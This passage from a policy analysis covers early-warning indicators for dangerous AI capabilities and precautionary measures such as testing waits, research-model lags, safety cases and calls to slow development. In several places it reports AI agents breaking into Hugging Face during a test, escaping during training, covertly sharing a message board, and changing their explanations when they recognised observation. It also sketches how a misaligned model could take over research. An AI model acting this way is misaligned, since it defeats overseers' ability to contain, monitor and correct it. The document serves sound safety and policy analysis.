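| Authorising a vaccine | 326 days for COVID (goal: 100 days) | No | Only if the goal is met | CEPI |
| Passing a law that takes effect | 12–23 months in California, 22 in New York, 51 in the EU | No | No | Public records of the laws |

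In the software rows, the time to write the PHP repair and the time to get it onto half of the sites that IPinfo followed add up to about 85 days. With two months' warning, an open model as good as the one that found the flaw would have arrived before the repair was written. With five months' warning, defenders would have had more than two months to install the repair. Both cases assume that somebody looks for the flaw as soon as the warning comes.

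They also assume one urgent repair at a time. IPinfo counted more than 17,000 newly published flaws a month in October and November, about four times the average for 2025. Hurried repairs can also cause problems. American officials said that patching had kept some systems from coming back during a days-long outage of the National Security Agency's internal network in November.

### Does preparation have to come before the test result?

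On one view, a trigger can start only those defences that somebody has already built and paid for. The managed websites support this. Their owners were safe within two days because a hosting company already had the staff and the means to update all the sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, had one full-time employee and relied on 14 mostly part-time contractors. The foundation said that without its funding several people could not have worked on the repair full time, eventually around the clock. The PHP Foundation (2026) had also announced a grant-funded security team in May, almost three months before Calif's report. Money that arrived in August would first have had to be spent on finding people who understood the code.

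The same view applies to laws. An early article in Transformer defending if-then commitments argued that if governments wait until a model crosses a tripwire and legislation then takes another 24 months, the rules may come too late. California's 23 months make that guess look reasonable. The article therefore called for an immediate legal framework that would require companies to write and keep commitments but leave the specific thresholds open.

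Others reply that people do not pay for defences against a danger nobody has demonstrated. PHP is good evidence for them too. A funded audit led developers to the weakness in 2024, but they left it alone for about two years, then made it their top priority the day a working attack arrived. IPinfo's other cases also fit this view. Most of the American university websites it checked switched to a new security certificate within a week because Google's Chrome browser was about to stop trusting the old one. But the number of exposed servers hardly fell in the two weeks after repairs for serious flaws in Java and Ruby came out, though IPinfo couldn't see how many owners had installed them. Governments can also move quickly when frightened. In March 2020 the United States enacted a relief package of about $2 trillion 16 days after the World Health Organization called COVID a pandemic.

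But these shocks were more concrete than a capability test. Calif had a working attack on a particular program, and by March 2020 people were dying. A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed a threshold gives an official much less to act on. Project Glasswing is the best example of a capability result that prompted funding before any disaster. But most of its named partners were large companies with security teams, and the funding was mainly credit for Anthropic's own product. It did little for the volunteers who had to write the fixes.

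The defenders' reply is therefore strongest for the quick steps at the end, such as installing an update, taking a site down or releasing money already budgeted. It is weak for training maintainers, replacing equipment and passing laws, which take longer than any warning the lag provides. The 100 Days Mission divides the work this way, with scientists studying virus families and testing vaccine methods in advance so that an outbreak starts only the final stage. If it succeeds, most of the 226 days saved compared with COVID will come from work done before anyone knew which virus was coming.

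Governments could divide their own work similarly. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that mature risk management for AI could take decades and that each change to a law means a new political battle. He suggested creating agencies with the budget to hire qualified people but limited powers, which lawmakers could strengthen later. After a test result, lawmakers would then only have to agree to extend the agency's powers. That could still take a year, but the agency would already have hired experts and learned how the companies work.

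## Which signals could warn earlier than capability tests?

Defences that take years to prepare need a signal that changes earlier than capability test results do. A leading indicator is a measure that changes before the capability of concern appears. It is useful as a warning only if it changes early enough to prepare those defences, people know the lead time in advance, and it raises few false alarms.

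How much an indicator's lead time varies matters as much as its usual length. If an indicator usually appears a year before a capability but sometimes only three months before, a government that needs ten months to prepare can't rely on it. Forecasters can measure this variation only after seeing both the indicator and the capability arrive several times. For a capability that no AI has yet had, they can only study milder abilities that have already arrived and hope that the lead time varies by a similar amount.

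False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that a dangerous capability is less than a year away, and that an indicator fires in 90 percent of the years when it should and 20 percent of the years when it shouldn't. In a hundred such years it would fire correctly 9 times and wrongly 18 times, so two alarms in three would be false. If a government waited for a second, equally accurate indicator to agree, and the two made their errors independently, about 69 percent of the alarms would be real, but the government would miss about one danger in five instead of one in ten. In practice the errors would often coincide, because many indicators draw on the same benchmarks.

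### Extrapolated trends

The simplest indicator is a line on a chart. If a capability stands at x, doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at D, the time left is

d × log₂(D/x).

A time horizon of 16 hours would reach a danger level of 160 hours in about 13 months if it doubles every four months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven. Either would be plenty of warning for many defences, but the estimate depends heavily on the growth rate, which keeps changing.

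AISI first estimated from its own tests that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. For a capability three doublings away, the revision alone would have cut the expected warning time from 24 months to about 14.

A single measurement can also be too imprecise to show whether the rate of progress has changed. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical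 artefact.

Witkin's more basic objection, in *Against the METR graph*, is that the chart measures the wrong thing. Computers score METR's tasks automatically, models don't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. He concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity.

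This objection is too strong if the trend is only used as a warning. If benchmarks always overstated models' abilities by the same factor, the trend would still show how fast models were approaching a dangerous level, and forecasters would only have to adjust where they set that level. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) also describes applying the method outside programming, to areas including mathematics contests, scientific questions and simulated robotics. The objection is more serious if the factor is changing. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could do with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If the gap keeps widening, a trend line will warn too early about AI-driven research, and by an increasing amount.

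### The record of forecasts

Forecasters who use judgement as well as trends have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best 80 percent time horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May. At a four-month doubling time, the best model would have passed the experts' figure about two weeks later, seven months early. A company that had timed its safeguards by that forecast could have lost more than the six months it might need to respond.

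Even people at the centre of the field seem to make this error. On 14 January, a METR researcher made predictions for 2026. Only weeks later, the researcher wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the ones for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". In the autumn, the size of the speed-up in Anthropic's research again surprised METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

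Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress, such as the prediction that time horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress still sped up, with Greenblatt estimating that time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*, which described a very rapid takeoff.

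*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The argument was sensible, but Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by September.

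Forecasts are often off by several months, about as long as many responses take. People can still use a forecast to start preparing, provided they plan for the early end of its range, because the forecaster expects the median date to be too late half the time.

### Models that are still in training

Testing a checkpoint gives a warning that doesn't depend on predicting future models, but the warning can't be longer than the remaining training plus any time for finishing the model. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and uses computation at a constant rate. A developer who wants a sixfold margin, as in Google DeepMind's original rule, has to find the danger when the model has had a sixth of its final computation, on day 15. That leaves 75 days of training, and a wider margin could add at most 15 more. This might be long enough to build filters, but not to secure a model's weights against a state.

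An early checkpoint is also hard to test, because it hasn't yet had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that avoids this difficulty, called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over N pieces

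perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A perplexity of four means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. A developer can calculate it with little compute throughout pretraining, without building tasks or having to elicit the model's best performance.

A company watching perplexity would have had almost no warning of the 90-fold increase in METR's time horizon estimate between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the two models, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity according to OpenAI's own figures. METR's estimate rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. Nearly all the improvement came from training after the stage that perplexity measures.

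Perplexity has begun to improve again since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead. But Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, so a score doesn't show how close a model is to a dangerous ability. Companies also split text into tokens differently and use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz still thinks perplexity is useful as one measure among several. It is probably best at showing that a large jump in capability is coming, which would give a developer reason to test that model sooner and more often.

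### Easier tasks that come first

A developer can also test a model on the parts of a dangerous task before it can do the whole task. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model must complete them all and has the same chance of succeeding at each.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but a test that counts only completed attacks would show almost no improvement. After that, the whole-attack score climbs steeply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reviews research suggesting that all-or-nothing scoring causes many apparent jumps in AI ability. When researchers instead measured the probabilities that models gave to the right answers, the sudden jumps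 turned into smooth, predictable improvement.

AISI's 32-step network attack works this way, because testers can record how far each model gets. The main weakness is that steps aren't equally hard. A model may master nine steps and fail at the tenth for years, which would produce a long false alarm. Or better tools may suddenly supply the one step it lacks, which would leave very little warning. In the 2025 biology trial, novices did better with AI on most of the separate tasks but not on the whole sequence. Their gains on the separate tasks could be an early sign of real help or just chance.

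Precursor tasks are most informative where models still do badly, as they do on the tasks needing research judgement that Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests in November. For example, it would be easy to recognise when a model first designs a useful test, though nobody knows how long before fully automated research that would happen.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Sarma and colleagues say the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. The levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under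 close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. By August it was at least collaborating on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of it fully by itself. To measure this, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation.

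This measure's weakness is that the company's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models always overrate AI's contribution by the same amount, both figures are too high but the trend is real. If their judgement changes, or if staff begin to record AI's contribution more fully, part of the increase could reflect changes in measurement. A modest bias could hardly explain a rise from 1 to 26 percent, but it could easily determine whether the index crosses a threshold.

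Outside evaluators could check this by having people rate just 400 of the tasks, chosen at random, without seeing Claude's ratings. That would be enough to estimate a 26 percent share to within about four percentage points. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

The index also didn't warn of Anthropic's acceleration, which METR dates from October 2025. Four months later, Claude still led under 1 percent of the work. AI may already have been helping a great deal as a collaborator, in which case the share it leads is the wrong thing to watch. Or the early gains may have had other causes. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The index is more promising as a warning of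 recursive self-improvement, since AI will presumably lead most research before it does all of it alone.

Two measurements are too few to extrapolate the index. A straight line through them reaches 50 percent in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve would have reached it in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, comes closer to measuring ability. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 percent at writing some of the code for running models. An average can therefore rise because AI has taken over routine work, while people still do the steps that limit the pace of research.

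OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to AI as it improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. If they delegate harder work, the success rate understates the improvement. The same report says that OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch AI's index, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 for the leading models since late 2024. So agents' success on short tasks doubled in seven months, while the models improved only slightly faster than the general trend. Either agents' success takes time to speed up model progress, which would make it a leading indicator, or its effect is small.

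### Measuring the speed-up itself

In 2025 METR tried a more direct method, a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools, and the method as a promising way to get early warning that AI was beginning to automate AI research.

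The advantage of a trial is that it doesn't rely on what people believe about their own productivity. A later METR study estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. This problem will probably get worse as the tools improve and fewer developers agree to work without them, leaving trials without a comparison group just as the answer becomes important.

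In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use estimates of this speed-up, which they call coding uplift, to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They previously relied on METR's time horizons, but it is unclear which horizon would correspond to such a system, or whether any finite horizon would.

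In the simple version of their method, the quantity that grows exponentially is the uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI. If the uplift is now u, the gain doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the time left is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives very different dates.

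| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months, from adjusted Anthropic surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed, as in the group's full model | September 2028 |

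The date moves by up to 20 months depending only on which plausible value is used for today's uplift. The staff surveys that support the fastest growth rely on self-assessment, which METR's trial found to be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Kokotajlo argues that a constant bias in the surveys would barely affect the doubling time, which is true as long as enthusiasm for AI hasn't been rising along with its usefulness.

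The method also gives forecasters a clearer target, because the uplift needed to make human coders dispensable is much less uncertain than the time horizon needed. Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the same three people chose the inputs. Their overall medians are further apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland, all assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

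### Should a leading indicator be a tripwire?

Sarma and colleagues advise against tying indicators to predetermined responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They therefore recommend using indicators to structure continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

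Every indicator above is uncertain, which supports this view. It would be unwise to make a company halt development because a staff survey averaged 4 or a trend line crossed a date. But the history can also support the opposite conclusion, because it suggests that indicators which only inform judgement are easy to ignore. Governments had not promised to act when AI passed those milestones, so their inaction is only weak evidence of what a binding rule would have achieved.

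Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI systems that substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. The second trigger also illustrates their warning about thresholds, because whether Anthropic had reached it in August depends on what "substantially automating" means. AI led 26 percent of the work there, about half the threshold, but the figure rises to more than 90 percent if close collaboration counts.

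A company could be required to respond to a leading indicator with something modest and quick, such as commissioning an outside evaluation or testing every checkpoint, while expensive safeguards would require stronger evidence. A false alarm would then take up a few weeks of evaluators' time. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research went further, since the company could meet it based on what it expected to happen.

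### What outsiders can check

| Indicator | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Trends in time horizons and benchmarks | Yes, for public models |
| Computing power and investment | Partly, from construction, company accounts and chip sales |
| Scores on precursor tasks | Yes, for public models |
| Randomised trials of developers | Yes, with public tools and willing volunteers |
| Perplexity and checkpoint tests | No, unless the developer shares the model or its data |
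| Anthropic's automation index | No, though evaluators inside the company could |
| OpenAI's success rates on research tasks | No, the company supplies the records and the method |
| Staff surveys of coding uplift | No |

Most indicators that outsiders can check describe public models, so they lag several months behind a company's own indicators. Computing power is an exception, because data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, but these trends show only that developers could train a more capable model, not what it would be able to do.

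Companies hold most of the evidence about AI-driven research. OpenAI wants the law to require laboratories to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. Naam praises OpenAI's openness and calls Anthropic irresponsible for redacting the strongest evidence in METR's study. Sarma and colleagues see a collective action problem, since a company that publishes alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. OpenAI accepted the first of these risks when it released its perplexity figures, which Pachocki said would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

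## What would be gained and lost by acting before a capability is shown?

A developer can also act without a positive test result, either because it can't show that a model is safe or because a rule requires it to wait regardless of the results. Nobody then has to decide whether a signal is strong enough to act on, but the developer will often guard against dangers that don't exist.

| Proposal | Delay it would remove | Time it would add |
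|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds with precautionary safeguards | Waiting for proof that a model has the capability | More than nine months in Anthropic's 2025 case |
| A fixed wait before internal use | None, but staff couldn't use a model until testers had had some time with it | 10 to 90 days per model |
| Only older models for AI research | Outsiders' delay in learning what the research models can do | Nine months per model |
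| Only public models for AI research | The same | Roughly two to four months, judging by Anthropic's recent models |
| A safety case before each stage | Looking for danger only after the model is in use | No fixed time |
| Deliberate slowing | None in particular, but every response gets more time | At least six weeks for Anthropic's next model |

A rule that keeps a model out of research for nine months would postpone the danger by less than nine months, because research would continue with older models.

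### Was Anthropic's precaution in biology a false alarm?

More than nine months after adding precautionary filters to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a rule that required proof, Anthropic would still not have had to install the filters when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The randomised trial found that AI gave novices no significant help, which seems to suggest that the filters were unnecessary. But calling the filters a "false alarm" can mean either that the models lacked the capability or that Anthropic was wrong to act on what it knew.

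The trial is weak evidence about the capability because its range of estimates was wide. If that range is an ordinary 95 percent interval, the result was only about 1.1 times as likely if AI gave no help as if it doubled a novice's chances. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally probable before the trial should have thought them nearly so afterwards.

Whether Anthropic was right to act depends on the cost of the response. Suppose that a safeguard costs C a year, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by p. It is worth having if

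p > C/L.

If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the filters cost $100 million a year, the filters are worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 100,000. A year's pause that cost $20 billion would have to lower that chance by more than 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but they show how the same uncertainty can justify filters without justifying a pause. Anthropic says it could introduce its safeguards at a reasonable cost, so introducing them was sensible even if the model later proves harmless.

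False alarms also damage credibility. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how frightening reports about AI agents are soon followed by "debunkings" that attribute them to poor programming or bad security. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers on environmental risks and claim no special knowledge of AI, accept that AI is dangerous in the wrong hands but expect narrower measures to be enough. Each time a company announces that it "cannot rule out" a danger and nothing follows, readers like them have more reason to ignore the next announcement.

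A precaution can also be hard to end. Quick biology tests are no longer reassuring, and a laboratory trial takes months, so Anthropic has no practical way to show that a new model doesn't need the filters. A company can keep operating with permanent filters, but a pause that lasted until somebody proved the model safe might never end.

Applying safeguards before a dangerous capability is shown can give companies more reason to test. A company that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to test less if they apply only after a positive result, but a reason to test more if they apply until tests rule the danger out, as long as a test could still do so.

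### A fixed wait before staff use a model

Under a waiting period, the developer has to hold a new model back even if tests find nothing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that a developer first send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but changing the weights would change the hash, so the developer couldn't swap in a different model later.

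Legislators would set the wait at 10 days and might raise it to 90. Wang expects that longer waits will be needed because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only on long tasks or when many agents work together.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any version, even a partly trained one, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weak models would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would be penalized. In an emergency, such as a model already doing damage, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with that incident.

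The hypothetical company from earlier finished training on 1 April, got its test result on 1 May, decided to act on 1 June and had safeguards ready on 1 October. The table shows the warning time for harm that begins when staff start using the model.

| Length of wait | Staff may use the model from | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 April | −30 days |
| 10 days | 11 April | −20 days |
| 14 days | 15 April | −16 days |
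| 60 days | 31 May | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 June | 60 days |

The 60-day wait would end the day before the company decided what to do. The 90-day wait would end a month after that decision, before the safeguards were finished, so somebody would have to extend it. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency do that.

The shortest waits would also be shorter than the 20 business days that outside evaluators often need. Miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* finds that the longest documented testing period for a recent model was apparently the four weeks METR had with GPT-5 before its release.

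Wang would let developers keep training a model during its wait. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to save fewer versions for testing. They would also keep finding better training methods during the wait, and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

The rule would not have prevented the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that the rule would have allowed, and another agent escaped during training in September. Waiting also wouldn't stop anyone from stealing the weights.

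Most waits would prove unnecessary. An unnecessary wait matters less than an unnecessary surprise alarm, because a company can plan for a fixed wait and nobody has to accuse it of anything. But if a company finished a model every eight weeks, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers about one generation behind its newest model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). In the model, a 60-day wait delays ASI by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If time horizons double every four months, a model 60 days older still has about 70 percent of the newer one's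 horizon.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that. Their figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed. Still, four months would cover most of the six-month response in the earlier examples, though only a sixth of the two years it might take to secure weights against states.

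### Limits on which models may do AI research

The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, with only AIs "trained at least 9 months ago" (as quoted by Wang) allowed to conduct or assist AI research. Under this rule, researchers on 1 December 2026 could have used only models trained by 1 March. Claude still led hardly any of Anthropic's research in February, so the rule might have undone much of the recent automation. If time horizons double every four months, the permitted models' horizons would be about a fifth as long as the newest models'.

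Nine months would leave time to respond after a study like METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic. But open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so developers not covered by the rule could do their research with better models than the companies that obeyed it. Their progress would also depend on how much computing power they had.

Lifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare such a lag with a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. They consider a cap equally good or slightly better, though they may change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a lag has more effect in the long term, as new models become much more useful than old ones. Politics aside, they would prefer to combine the two.

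They also consider a freeze, which would bar any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. Unlike a lag, which needs only a date, a freeze would have the same problems as evaluation triggers, because somebody would have to notice that a model had crossed the level.

Brinton proposes restricting companies to publicly released models for their research. He argues that this would let outsiders see what is driving progress without badly hurting companies' revenue or giving up the United States' lead over China, though he does not think it would slow development enough by itself. The time it would add depends on how soon a company releases each model. For Anthropic, the average delay before release has equaled about two months of progress.

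Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to either release Mythos sooner or stop using it for research during the roughly four months when it kept the model from the public. An earlier release would have shortened the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. The rule therefore suits risks from research inside the company better than risks from hacking.

AI Futures Notes similarly argues for publicly releasing a model that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using it for that research. A misaligned model that took over a company's research could pass its aims on to its successors, and by the time one of them was ready for release, it might be too late to intervene. Public release also lets many more people discover what the model can do. The post accepts that release would increase the near-term risk of misuse and let rivals use the model in their own research, which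 it calls plausibly the biggest downside.

### A safety case before the next stage

In January 2025, METR called for better forecasts, made before training starts, of what a model will be able to do. Such a forecast can support a safety case like the one in METR's draft policy, which requires a developer to deal with a danger before it exists.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which a model is trained and tested in isolation, then used by staff, then released. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review, and the company has introduced safety cases. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases but doesn't say by how much.

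In the reviews OpenAI describes, the company judges whether its protections are sufficient for a model that already exists, so a new ability could still surprise it during training, when only isolation and monitoring would limit the damage.

Evidence for a safety case can also be mixed. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests of models using a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent for Astra. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations. If a model behaves better in tests because it recognises them, a low rate of misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety.

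Companies could also write cases that satisfy the rules without making models safer. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says he doesn't know how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 in addition to its own scaling policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the public has to trust people close to the company.

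### The calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter calling on governments to "pace" frontier AI development. The debate grew sharper after the Hugging Face break-in. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed when they learned that OpenAI's models had effectively shared a message board for months during training.

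In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay behind Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) summarises the essay as arguing for a slowdown because AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it, and because existing models are already misaligned enough to cause catastrophic damage, though not yet capable enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Millar finds the companies' statements full of contradictions, given how many safety failures they had just reported.

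In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes people can build it safely. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

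Others want to go further. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's study of Anthropic, Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI able to take over AI research from around 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would ideally like an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz also wants more time, but thinks the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 is somewhat below 50%.

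Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This is another if-then commitment, with the preparation done beforehand. Their criteria for acting now include low costs even if the danger never appears, which is a sensible way to limit the harm from false alarms.

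Opponents of regulation argue that it would cause the United States to lose ground to China. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* describes an arms race that neither country is willing to slow, but argues that a permanent race is likely to lead to disaster if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, so he considers competition a weaker objection to slowing down than Amodei does.

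Commercial motives make the companies' own proposals suspect. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold these views about safety, but he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals, many of them Chinese open-weight models. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. A rule that only large companies could afford to follow would support that objection. A fixed wait, or a requirement to publish models before using them for research, would favour large companies less.

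Slowing down also delays the benefits of advanced AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a delay of 126 days would result in about 2 million deaths that it would have prevented. With some 8 billion people alive, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 4,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold would be about 1 in 800.

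Bostrom cites people who think that even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. Anyone who accepts that the risk is that large should think a four-month delay is worthwhile if it makes AI noticeably safer. But if companies didn't use the time for safety work, or a less careful developer used it to catch up, the delay could lead to deaths without making anyone safer.

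The US government has restricted releases more than development. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, says that in June 2026 the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable over security fears. GPT-5.6 was then limited to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials, seemed to know how a company could get a wider release approved. The policy came close to what AI Futures Notes warns against, delaying public access while companies keep developing their models. Because the government had published no standard, restrictions prompted by a false alarm could also last indefinitely.

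The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require American companies to pace development at once, with little preparation. Amodei's outline for legislation would also let authorities stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the model posed an unacceptable risk.

### What companies had adopted by December 2026

The companies have voluntarily adopted the milder versions of these proposals. Anthropic has a 14-day wait, and OpenAI has safety reviews. Both have also promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, although Mowshowitz thinks neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

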